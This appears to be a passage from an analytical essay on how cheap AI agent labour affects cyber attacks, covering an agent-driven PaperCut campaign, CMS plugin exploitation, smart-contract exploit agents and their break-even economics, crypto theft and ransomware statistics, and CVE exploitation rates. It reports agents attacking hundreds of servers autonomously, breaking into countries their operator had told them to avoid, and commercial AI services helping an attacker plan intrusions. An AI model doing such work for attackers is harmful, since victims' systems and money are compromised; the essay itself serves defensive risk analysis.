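The four-hour start is weaker evidence of AI's ability than it looks, because other people had already found the flaws and the patches showed roughly where they were. The attacker also searched for published exploits. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that, by 31 August, a module for testing the flaws was available in Metasploit, a widely used security toolkit, so the agents may have had a working example to learn from.

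The labour saved after that is clearer. Blackpoint found that the attacker's tools could work on up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. The tools grouped 291 failed attempts by cause so that the next round could try something different on each group. Blackpoint's analysts consider this reduction in human effort more important than any new technique. GreyNoise told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026). A person who spent just one hour on each of the 440 servers would have needed 11 forty-hour weeks, which would have cost about $27,000 at $62 an hour.

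Speed also gave the attacker more targets. By 10 September, according to PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), most customers had installed a patch or put their server behind a firewall, and reports of new break-ins had slowed considerably. A team that needed 11 weeks would have found few servers still open to attack.

This campaign belongs to the second half of the long tail, low-value victims. PaperCut was popular enough to attract attackers long before they had agents, though it is far less common than WordPress and the longest target list Blackpoint recovered had only 4,107 addresses. In 2023, affiliates of the Clop and LockBit ransomware operations exploited other flaws in the same software, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). PaperCut's chief executive recalls that much of the damage that year came after the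 details were public, when more groups began attacking exposed servers at scale.

Schools and libraries that used PaperCut were therefore already worth attacking when people had to do the work, at least for the initial break-in. The ability of a single attacker to keep working inside hundreds of networks at once seems to be new. It is not known whether this was profitable. GreyNoise can't tell whether the attacker meant to pass the access on to others or use it for theft or ransomware.

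### Website plugins

Plugins add functions to a website, such as a booking form or a music player. Many have few users, so they should be among the first targets if low-cost exploits are drawing attackers to rarely used software.

In July 2026, Australia's cyber security centre issued its highest level of warning about attacks on websites around the world (ASD's ACSC, *Large-scale exploitation campaign targeting website content management systems (CMS)*). The attackers searched for vulnerable websites and installed webshells on them. Many of the victims were small and medium-sized Australian businesses. *Australia Alerts Organizations to Ongoing CMS Exploitation Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces the list of 17 targeted products, most of them WordPress plugins. Patches existed for all the flaws, some since 2024 (iTnews, *Second alert from ACSC in two months*).

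Infosecurity Magazine's *Australian Cyber Agency Warns of Global CMS Exploitation Campaign* reports that the centre thought the speed of the scanning and exploitation could be a sign of AI tools. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary scripts could already search the internet within an hour and use a known exploit on whatever they found.

The list also fits poorly with the idea that attackers are moving into rare software. AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), from an Australian organisation that helps its members deal with cyber attacks, describes the targets as popular platforms and plugins. Gravity Forms and Ninja Forms, two tools for adding forms to a website, are certainly popular. WavePlayer, a music player, and WPBookit, a booking tool, are much more obscure. The list gives no user numbers, so it doesn't show how rarely used the targets were.

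Attackers may have included obscure plugins because they were already attacking popular ones. Suppose a plugin runs on 2,000 websites, each worth $0.50 to an attacker, and an exploit for it costs $500. If servers and malware cost another $1,000, a campaign against that plugin alone loses $500. But an attacker who has already paid for those to attack Gravity Forms makes $500 by adding the obscure plugin. WordPress makes this easy because its plugins share a platform and a single scan can check for many of them. Having few users therefore protects a program less if it shares a platform with popular ones.

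Better reporting could also partly explain why content management systems make up a large share of VulnCheck's recent additions. The number of known plugin flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking. In the week of 6 to 12 July, Wordfence (2026), a service that catalogues WordPress flaws, added 311 flaws in 254 plugins and 8 themes, with contributions from 167 researchers. Two weeks later, it added 223 flaws, with contributions from 88. If AI tools bring in more researchers, more flaws get an identifying number. Attacks that security companies would once have logged as unidentified can then count as exploitation of a known flaw, even if attackers have changed nothing.

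Attacks on small plugins also predate today's agents. One product on the Australian list, Simple File List, has a flaw with a CVE number from 2020. Two others, GutenKit and Hunk Companion, were patched in 2024, and attackers kept attacking websites that hadn't installed the patches.

A better test would use the same detection equipment each year and compare how many users the newly exploited plugins have. If cheap exploits were drawing attackers to rarer software, the typical plugin under attack would have fewer users each year. Without such figures, the July campaign is good evidence that small businesses get attacked through their plugins but weak evidence that AI has changed which plugins attackers choose. Attackers were also still exploiting popular code. WordPress announced flaws in its core software on 17 July, and CISA added two of them to its list of exploited flaws within four days,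 according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026).

Victims' own money may matter less when attackers use a hacked website to reach its visitors than it does in extortion. In May 2026, the Australian centre warned that hacked WordPress sites of legitimate businesses were passing malware to visitors. A florist with no money can be valuable to such an attacker if enough people visit her website.

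### Organisations that are slow to modernise

Many organisations put off security work because they expect attackers to ignore them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that AI will soon prove that expectation wrong. These organisations run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. They include both small and very large firms, so not all of them are low-value victims.

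To show how common such organisations are, Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. They suggest that managers budget for the attacks they expect. A company that would lose $200,000 in a break-in, and puts the chance at 1% a year, has reason to spend up to $2,000 a year on prevention. If the chance rose to 10%, it would have reason to spend up to $20,000. Even that is less than society would want, because much of the harm from stolen data falls on customers.

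Murphy and Stone say managers could reasonably expect few attacks because attacks needed people at many steps, few people had the skills, and some of those who did were afraid of arrest. AI weakens all these limits. Agents can run more of the attack, beginners can get expert help, and investigators may find fewer of the habits and reused tools they use to identify attackers. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to turn vulnerability disclosures into exploits much faster, so that catching up with today's well-run companies would no longer be enough.

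Their main example of how hard it is to catch up is Equifax, an American credit agency. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory of its systems, but it had finished neither.

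The Equifax breach is evidence that slow organisations struggle to change even after a warning, but not that attackers used to ignore such organisations. Equifax held some of the most valuable personal data in the United States, and the attackers worked for the Chinese state, which would probably have paid for the labour anyway.

Murphy and Stone's premise that attackers are scarce is also an inference. They see many vulnerable companies and few damaging attacks, and conclude that a shortage of trained people must have limited the attacks. In Herley's models, the same gap arises because most victims would yield little money. Cheap agents should cause a surge in attacks if skilled people were the bottleneck, but a much smaller one if the bottleneck is getting money out of victims. Murphy and Stone's own account of WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017, fits Herley's explanation better. The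 worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers with no human effort for each one, two months after the patch came out. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, or roughly a dollar per computer.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI will also help defenders write fixes, review code, keep inventories and spot intruders, and they expect code review to favour defenders in the long run. An automatic inventory might well have found the server that Equifax forgot. But they argue that slow organisations often haven't installed fixes that already exist. Google's security researchers report that software makers meet the deadline for fixing 97% of the zero-days the researchers find, but many customers then don't install the patch. Each company's network is also different, so connecting new defensive tools to it takes money and staff that these organisations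 have already failed to provide.

Murphy and Stone argue that managers shouldn't wait until attacks increase, because everyone would then be trying to hire the same few security experts, and replacing old systems can take years. This is a good reason for a company that expects to be attacked to start early. They also point out that break-ins harm customers and the public, but that is more a reason for governments to act than for the company to spend its own money.

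Finally, attackers might hold back for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone think such restraint gets harder as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict the damage they will cause. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread disruption. More recently, the PaperCut attacker's agents broke into servers in countries he had told them to avoid.

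The PaperCut campaign offers some support for the rest of the argument. In 2025, Murphy and Stone had to assume that attackers could get a capable model, and this attacker did so easily. One of the agents' routes to full control relied on Windows flaws from 2021 that the victims had not patched. Basic defences also worked at least once, when a web filter run by Cloudflare stopped the agents from breaking into a server. In July, ASD's ACSC had warned small businesses that AI would let attackers target many victims at once, especially through their websites.

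But some PaperCut victims may have patched promptly. The company's first two emergency patches did not fully protect servers. The third came out at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, eight minutes before the agents launched their main campaign, so an administrator who installed every patch on the day it appeared could still have been exposed. Taking the server off the public internet, as PaperCut had advised on 27 August, was a surer protection and did not require a patch.

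## What still limits attackers when labour is nearly free

The boldest forecast about cheap attack labour goes well beyond print servers and website plugins. As an argument, it runs like this:

- the price of skilled labour kept attackers away from most weak targets;
- AI agents now do that labour for almost nothing;
- so attackers will soon go after every weak target there is.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked in a research programme run with Anthropic, came close to this view in December 2025. They predicted that attackers would send agents to probe any code, however obscure, that leads to valuable assets. This prediction doesn't cover many weak targets, because most of them don't have valuable assets.

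Labour has become almost free for some steps, such as breaking into a practice website for $4.61, but Calif's two-day exploit still took thousands of dollars' worth of work. Even if every step were that cheap, other costs could still stop an attack. Suppose an attack takes $30 of labour and $5 of everything else. If an agent does the labour for 50 cents, victims who yield between $5.50 and $35 become worth attacking, but those who yield less than $5.50 still aren't. The effect of cheap labour therefore depends heavily on how large the other costs are and whether AI lowers them too.

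### Contracts that pay the thief at once

The forecast is most likely to be right about smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency without anyone's approval. They run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can look up how much a contract holds, and often its code. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain, and an exploit that works on the real one delivers the money immediately. The attacker doesn't need to negotiate with a victim or worry about a bank reversing the payment.

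Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested an agent called A1 on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. The agent got a copy of the blockchain from before each theft and five tries to write a profitable exploit. It ran twice on each contract with each of six language models. The 432 runs cost $335, and the agent exploited 26 of the contracts at least once. These exploits would have taken $9.33 million on the real blockchain, $8.59 million of it from a single contract.

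The study also supports the idea that the labour required held thieves back, at least in this case. In half of the thefts that Gervais and Zhou could time, the flaw had been open for more than 24 days before anyone used it. Thieves faced few other obstacles, so the most likely reason for the delay is that nobody had found the flaw, though some contracts may have held too little money at first.

Since somebody had already robbed all 36 contracts, the agent never wasted money on a secure one. To find out when it pays to check contracts that are mostly secure, Gervais and Zhou imagine an attacker and a defender who scan every new contract with the same tool. Each has an even chance of getting to a flaw before the other. The expected profit from one scan is

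attacker: ρ × V / 2 − c

defender: ρ × b × V / 2 − c

where

- ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw;
- V is the amount an exploit would take;
- c is the cost of a scan;
- b is the reward for reporting a flaw, as a share of V.

The attacker's break-even point comes from the density test in Herley's model, with the gain halved because of the rival. Suppose one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, a scan costs $3, and the defender's reward is 10% of what an exploit would take. The attacker then breaks even when an exploit takes $6,000, and the defender when it would take $60,000. If only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, these figures rise to $600,000 and $6 million.

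The tenfold difference comes entirely from the 10% reward, and it grows over time because each side can spend its income on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 reward for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou warn that defenders may not be able to afford scanning unless rewards approach the full amount at risk or defenders' costs fall to a tenth.

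But the defender in this model is a bounty hunter who checks other people's contracts. A developer who scans her own contract before releasing it protects all of its money and has no rival yet, so a $3 scan is worthwhile once the contract will hold $3,000. She also has to fix the flaws she finds, and agents are worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberChainBench* that the best agents exploited 43.7% of the flawed contracts in their tests and correctly patched only 23.4%.

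The attacker's $6,000 is also somewhat low. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 per run as a high estimate for their most expensive model, o3-pro, but its runs averaged $3.59. The formula also assumes that the tool never misses a flaw, although o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs. With both corrections, and assuming that the attacker and the defender miss the same flaws, the attacker breaks even at about $13,000, not counting servers and staff.

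Xiao and colleagues ran agents, in simulation only, against 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws on 3 October 2025. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts. That is a rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou had to assume, though two cases are very few to calculate a rate from. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The two exploits would have taken $3,694, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit.

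Other people soon found both flaws. An anonymous hacker with good intentions rescued the money from one contract and returned it to its owners. A thief drained about $1,000 from the other four days after the agent found the flaw. The larger exploit was worth about $2,500, so an attacker beaten to either exploit by a rival would have lost money on the whole scan.

Those margins have probably improved since. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell as much, the smaller of the two exploits would roughly have paid for the scan. Timing matters at least as much as computing. The flaw worth $2,500 in October could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's token had more money behind it.

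### More thefts in 2026, but mostly not tiny ones

If agents made every weak contract worth robbing, there should have been many more thefts in 2026, most of them small. Three companies that track stolen cryptocurrency compared the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Their figures appear in TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and, for Global Ledger, Sypalo and Syrotin's *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (2026).

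| Count | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 83 | 207 | +149% |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | 119 | 224 | +88% |
| CertiK, all incidents | 345 | 344 | No real change |
| CertiK, without phishing | 213 | 281 | +32% |

The companies clearly count different things, but all of them show growth when phishing is excluded. Some of that growth may come from better detection. Another company, Blockaid, found a much steeper rise than anyone else. It verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026* (2026).

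TRM Labs puts the median theft at about $219,000, more than 16 times the corrected break-even point of $13,000. Thefts seem to be getting smaller, though. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Immunefi that the median loss in decentralised finance, meaning financial services built from smart contracts, has fallen by 75% since 2022. Immunefi credits better security, but the median would also fall if thieves had moved on to contracts holding less money. The trackers also probably miss the smallest thefts, such as the one of about $1,000 that Xiao and colleagues noticed.

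Better evidence for cheap labour comes from old contracts. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers exploited 73 code flaws in contracts at least a year old. They exploited 45 in all of 2025, so the rate more than tripled. Natalie Newson, who investigates thefts at CertiK, thinks attackers are using AI to read far more code than they could before. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, found that thieves took $36.7 million from projects that had never published verified source code. The thieves had to work out what those contracts did from the compiled code, which used to take an expert.

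However, old contracts can still hold a lot of money. Blockport's *Forgotten DeFi contracts cost $22.5M; Raydium loses $1.34M* lists ten thefts from retired contracts, averaging $2.25 million each. The thieves may have needed cheap labour to find the money, but the sums left behind were large enough to make the thefts worthwhile without it.

Attacks on the keys and systems that control funds made up 15% of incidents but 76% of losses, by TRM Labs' count. Two thefts in April, which the company links to North Korea, took about $577 million. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), citing TRM's analysis, reports that those attackers also appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. Rich targets were always worth the cost of skilled labour, but attackers can evidently still use more of it.

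### Keeping the stolen money

Thieves who exploit a smart contract take cryptocurrency on a public ledger, where investigators can watch it move. Sypalo and Syrotin found that thefts became public after an average of 18 hours in the first half of 2026, down from 37 a year earlier. The average time between disclosure and the thief's first deposit with an exchange or a mixer, a service that hides where money came from, rose from 51 hours to 76. Over the same period, the share of stolen value that victims got back rose from 4.6% to 10.9%.

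Losing 11% of the takings won't put many thieves off. But in three of the 224 cases, the thieves agreed to return the money for a bounty of about 10%. Such deals aren't typical, but unless these thieves feared that somebody had already identified them, they must have expected laundering and the risk of arrest to reduce the money's value to them by at least nine-tenths. A thief who plans on such a deal from the start earns the same as the bounty hunter in the model, and so breaks even at $60,000 rather than $6,000.

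AI makes part of this work cheaper, because agents can do much of the monetisation that takes place on the blockchain itself. When Xiao and colleagues had two models exploit the same flaw, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus searched for every pool of money with the same weakness. In one of Gervais and Zhou's tests, the agent A1 created tokens that it couldn't sell on any exchange, so it redeemed them with the project that had issued them.

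Attackers have less influence over people who can refuse or freeze a payment. After one of the April thefts, the council that oversees the Arbitrum blockchain temporarily rewrote a core contract and moved $71 million out of the thief's reach. Thieves can use agents to split up the money and move it between blockchains faster, but tracing companies can also use agents to follow it.

AI may help more with fraud, where the victims send the money themselves. Cointelegraph quotes a Chainalysis estimate that scam operations using AI take $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those that don't. AI may not explain the difference, since large gangs may have adopted it sooner.

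### Which contracts to check, and who gets there first

On the blockchain Xiao and colleagues studied, developers released 9.4 million contracts in six months. Scanning them all at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. Xiao and colleagues cut the number to 2,849 with ordinary filters, such as whether the contract had published code and at least $1,000 of tradable money behind it. Filtering is easy because each contract's holdings are visible on the blockchain. Attackers can also easily check whether an exploit makes money by running it on a private copy of the blockchain.

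An attacker outside a company's network can't see how much the firm would pay to get its files back, and can't make an exact copy of its systems to practise on. The Enron experiment showed that AI can search a victim's files cheaply, but the attacker still has to pay for the break-in before learning that the victim has nothing valuable. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the smart-contract results carry over to ordinary software, but these limits are one reason to doubt that they do so fully.

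The computing bill also depends on the model's success rate and the cost of infrastructure, as well as the model's price. The table uses the average costs and success rates that Gervais and Zhou measured on flawed contracts in mid-2025. The last column adds $3 per run for infrastructure, a figure they use in a separate calculation.

| Model | Model cost per run | Successful runs | Cost per working exploit | With $3 of infrastructure per run |
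|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15% | $0.20 | $19.80 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43% | $0.81 | $7.77 |
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54% | $6.62 | $12.16 |

The cheapest model is by far the best buy on model charges alone, but the worst once infrastructure is included, because the attacker pays $3 for infrastructure on every attempt, including failures. When the model costs three cents, making it cheaper saves almost nothing.

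By June 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.5, cost $2.39 per case in tests by Huang and colleagues. The best agents were still not free, and the expense would add up for an attacker with a million unpromising contracts to try.

Competition also reduces each attacker's income, and cheap agents increase competition because more people can afford to take part. Under the formula's assumptions, if ten attackers scanned every contract with equal chances, each would break even on contracts holding $30,000. A contract holding $20,000 still wouldn't be safe, because some of the ten would give up and scanning would become profitable again for the rest. Under the same assumptions, only contracts holding less than $3,000 are safe from profit-seekers, because even a lone attacker wouldn't bother with them. Competition therefore doesn't protect contracts unless the rival is someone like the hacker who rescued the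 money in October 2025.

### Victims who have to decide to pay

Extortionists make money only if the victim agrees to pay, unlike thieves who drain a smart contract. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that its clients' median payment halved to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the average nearly tripled to $1.88 million. A few very large payments pulled the average up. Many came from law firms whose confidential files had been stolen by a group called Silent Ransom, mostly by tricking people rather than exploiting software.

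Most ransomware victims don't pay. Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* reports Coveware's finding that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, when the median victim had 362 employees. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of surveyed victims paid, but this counts only organisations whose data the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. If nobody else paid, the share for all attacks would be 27%, close to Coveware's figure.

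These rates allow an estimate of the smallest profitable ransom. If each break-in by an agent costs $230, the hypothetical figure used earlier, and 23% of victims pay, the attacker spends about $1,000 per paying victim. A ransom of $2,000 would then be profitable, and many corner shops could pay it. Being poor therefore doesn't protect a business from an attacker whose only expense is computing, unless the business is very poor.

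The actual median ransom is 150 times that cost, partly because the figures leave out the smallest victims. A corner shop is unlikely to hire a professional negotiator, and the survey that Sophos commissioned covered only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. If attackers were already extorting $2,000 from thousands of small shops, those payments wouldn't appear in either source. The rest of the gap probably reflects costs and risks that agents haven't removed, such as laundering, partners' shares and possible arrest. These make one payment of $150,000 much more attractive than 75 payments of $2,000.

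Still, extorting many small victims was profitable before agents could carry out the break-ins. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes how the ransomware group Akira attacks as many organisations as it can, whatever their size. Akira demands less than its competitors, and an above-average share of its victims pay. In July and August 2025, it used a single vulnerability to attack a record number of organisations. Cheaper labour should suit such a group well.

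Smaller organisations are also easier to attack, but not by much. In the Sophos survey, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Attackers succeed about 1.2 times as often against the smaller group. If both cost the same to attack, a large organisation is the better target when a small one would pay less than four-fifths as much. Agents let the attacker go after both instead of choosing between them.

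### An attacker who moved on

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The AWS security report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as one person or a small group with limited skills who wanted money. The attacker got in through administration pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and did not exploit any vulnerability in the firewalls' software.

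The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for much of the rest, including to plan attacks, write tools and suggest what to do when stuck inside a network. In one case the attacker gave a service a full map of a victim's internal systems, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further in. AWS says that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-funded development team. One tool sorted victims' networks by size and ranked the targets within them. In several organisations the attacker copied the entire database of login details and targeted the backups, which is often preparation for ransomware.

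Well-defended networks mostly defeated this attacker. According to the attacker's notes, attacks repeatedly failed because victims had patched their software, closed the connections the attacks needed or were running versions without the flaw. The attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker left and looked for easier targets.

This attacker behaved like the work-averse attacker of Allodi and his co-authors, who sticks to what already works, but for a different reason. AWS found that the attacker couldn't adapt exploits, find out why one had failed or think of another approach. An attacker who can't do the work may look exactly like one who doesn't think it worth the effort. The AI services of early 2026 gave this attacker plenty of labour but not the skill to deal with surprises. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), by the threat-tracking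 company Recorded Future, describes a similar pattern elsewhere and concludes that AI mostly added to methods that criminals already used.

More capable agents should make attackers less inclined to move on from hard targets. For a person who can work on only one network at a time, a hard target is hardly ever a better use of the day than the next easy one. Someone with hundreds of agents can attack both, so the hard target only has to yield more than the computing spent on it. Six months later, the PaperCut attacker's tools kept retrying where they had failed. Cheap labour therefore probably weakens work aversion, but a strong defence still works if it pushes the expected cost of an attack above what the victim is worth.

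Limited access to capable models delays attackers more than it stops them. In the FortiGate case, the attacker used commercial models in every phase of the operation, even though the providers could refuse requests. Open-weight models, the usual alternative when a provider refuses, were much weaker in the A1 tests: DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 succeeded in 17% and 18% of their runs, about a third of o3-pro's rate. Gervais and Zhou ran those tests in mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. Limited access matters most for hard targets, where a weaker model fails however many times it is run.

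Fear of arrest also limits attackers, but it is harder to measure than computing costs. Suppose a criminal would give up $1 million to stay out of prison, and each further victim adds a one-in-10,000 chance of going to prison. Each victim then adds risk equivalent to losing $100, far more than the cost of the computing. On these invented figures, nobody with less than $100 to take would be worth attacking, even if agents were free.

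AI could reduce that risk. One person with agents needs fewer accomplices who might talk, and may also be harder to identify, as Murphy and Stone expect. Criminals in countries that tolerate attacks on foreigners already have little to fear. But an attacker with more victims has more people looking for him. Amazon's researchers learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. Investigators also found exploit_agent and the PaperCut attacker's files on exposed servers. Careful attackers leave less to find, so these campaigns are probably harder to follow than the known cases suggest. Detecting a campaign also may not lead to an arrest. AWS shared technical evidence and helped disrupt the FortiGate attacker's work, but its account doesn't name a suspect.

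### How many more attacks

The most systematic attempt to put numbers on all this comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors:

harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors together give the volume of attacks. The researchers used past cases and threat reports to estimate the factors for each of nine scenarios, assuming attackers made almost no use of AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For one scenario they asked nine security experts, who gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They also had language models play the part of experts to get more estimates. A simulation then drew many random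 values from the estimated ranges to produce an overall range for the harm.

The AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. More attacks, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed, but none of these accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently gained more.

The volume estimates are among the least certain in the study. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they would strike, than about chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. The language models often predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the human experts did, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Their estimates also start from scores on two benchmarks, which measure whether a model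 can complete a technical task, not whether a criminal can launder the proceeds.

A large increase in attacks can cause a much smaller increase in harm. Suppose attacks rise sixfold, but the additional victims each lose only a tenth as much as the old ones, because attackers had passed them over for having little to take. Total harm then rises by just half. The cryptocurrency figures for 2026 loosely fit this pattern. TRM Labs counted two and a half times as many thefts as a year before, while CertiK calculates that losses rose by about 28%, excluding the $1.45 billion theft from the exchange Bybit that dominated the 2025 figures. With that theft included, total losses fell by more than half.

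## How many published flaws are exploited, and how soon

Investigators can count cryptocurrency thefts fairly well because a public ledger records every payment. Attacks on ordinary software leave no such record, so the usual substitute is the exploitation rate, the share of published CVEs with evidence of real attacks over a stated period. This rate has fallen while AI agents were getting cheaper and better, which seems to be evidence against the prediction that cheap labour would lead attackers to exploit many more flaws. The strength of that evidence depends on how the rate is calculated.

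### One fraction, several answers

The exploitation rate is the share of CVEs published in a given period that attackers exploited. Estimates differ mostly because each publisher has its own rules for which flaws count as exploited.

Garrity's study for VulnCheck counts 495 flaws of any age that first showed evidence of attacks between January and June 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), so the 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used.

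Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. That leaves 141 flaws for January to August 2026. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the rate as 0.23%, or one flaw in 431. *New Report* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, counts only flaws of high or critical severity, and lists 40 newly exploited and 8,539 published in the second quarter of 2026.

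| Who counts, and what | Exploited (E) | Published (P) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age, first half of 2026 | 495 | About 35,400 | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, only those attacked within 31 days of publication | 191 | About 35,400 | 0.5% |
| Google, disclosed and exploited January to August 2026 | 141 | About 60,800 | 0.23% |
| Rapid7, high and critical severity, second quarter of 2026 | 40 | 8,539 | 0.5% |

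The two approximate totals follow from the published rates.

The measured rate also depends on who is looking for attacks. In VulnCheck's data, 79 sources were the first to report attacks on at least one flaw, and CISA was first for only 19 of the 495 flaws. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, and put vulnerable decoy copies online. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after they received CVE numbers. The decoys eventually recorded attacks on eight flaws. All eight are on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, but OpenEMR's 2026 exploitation rate is zero by CISA's list because it includes none of them.

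In that case a single company, VulnCheck, published the flaws, set up the decoys, recorded the attacks and added them to its own list. This is useful to hospitals, but it means E grows partly because VulnCheck works harder. VulnCheck had also published 34 of the 495 flaws in its half-year study.

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures sells related products or services. VulnCheck sells data about exploited flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws are harmless and that CISA's free list misses many of the harmful ones. Rapid7 sells tools for finding and reducing exposure, and Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for paying clients, so both have reason to stress how fast attackers are. Google also sells AI models, and Cisco and Verizon sell security services alongside their network businesses.

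These interests probably affect headlines more than counts. Rapid7 (2026) announced in a press release that newly exploited vulnerabilities "jumped from 8% to 40%" in the second quarter. In its summary of the same report, the company gives 40 as a number of flaws and describes it as roughly steady. The percentage in the press release seems to be a misreported count. A vendor's figure deserves a little more trust when it is less useful for marketing, as the steady count of 40 is.

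### Why recent flaws look safer than they are

Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 June, attackers start using it in July, and somebody notices in September. A count made at the end of June, or even August, would include it as unexploited. Such counts therefore tend to understate the share of recent flaws that will eventually be exploited.

The delay between publication and exploitation is often long. In the first half of 2026, only 39% of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws had shown evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication, and 30% had taken more than a year. If every month's flaws followed this pattern, a count made a month after publication would find about two-fifths of those that attackers eventually exploit. The true fraction is probably lower, because the oldest flaws come from years when far fewer were published. Similarly, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found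 that flaws from 2025 or earlier made up a third of the entries on CISA's list for the first nine months of 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, but warns that these figures may change as researchers discover past incidents.

Late discovery matters most when publications surge, because a new flaw counts as published immediately but may not count as exploited for months or years. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published CVEs rose by 45%, while VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but some of that fall may be due to the delay.

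VulnCheck's counts of flaws by age allow an estimate of how much of the recent fall this explains. They include a second set of 884 flaws, which fits the company's percentages for all of 2025. The table shows monthly averages for both sets because one covers twelve months and the other six.

| First evidence of attacks | 2025, per month | First half of 2026, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
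| By the day of publication | 21.3 | 19.3 | −9% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 6.7 | 12.5 | +88% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 19.0 | 26.0 | +37% |
| More than a year later | 26.7 | 24.7 | −8% |
| All | 73.7 | 82.5 | +12% |

If attackers had kept exploiting the same share of new flaws after the same delays, the 45% rise in publications would have raised the number attacked within 31 days from 28 a month to about 41. The number of older flaws attacked would have stayed at about 46 a month, because most of them were published before the surge. The total of roughly 86 would have been 1.5% of publications, compared with about 1.8% in 2025. So most of the drop to 1.4% would have happened even if attackers' interest in new flaws had not changed.

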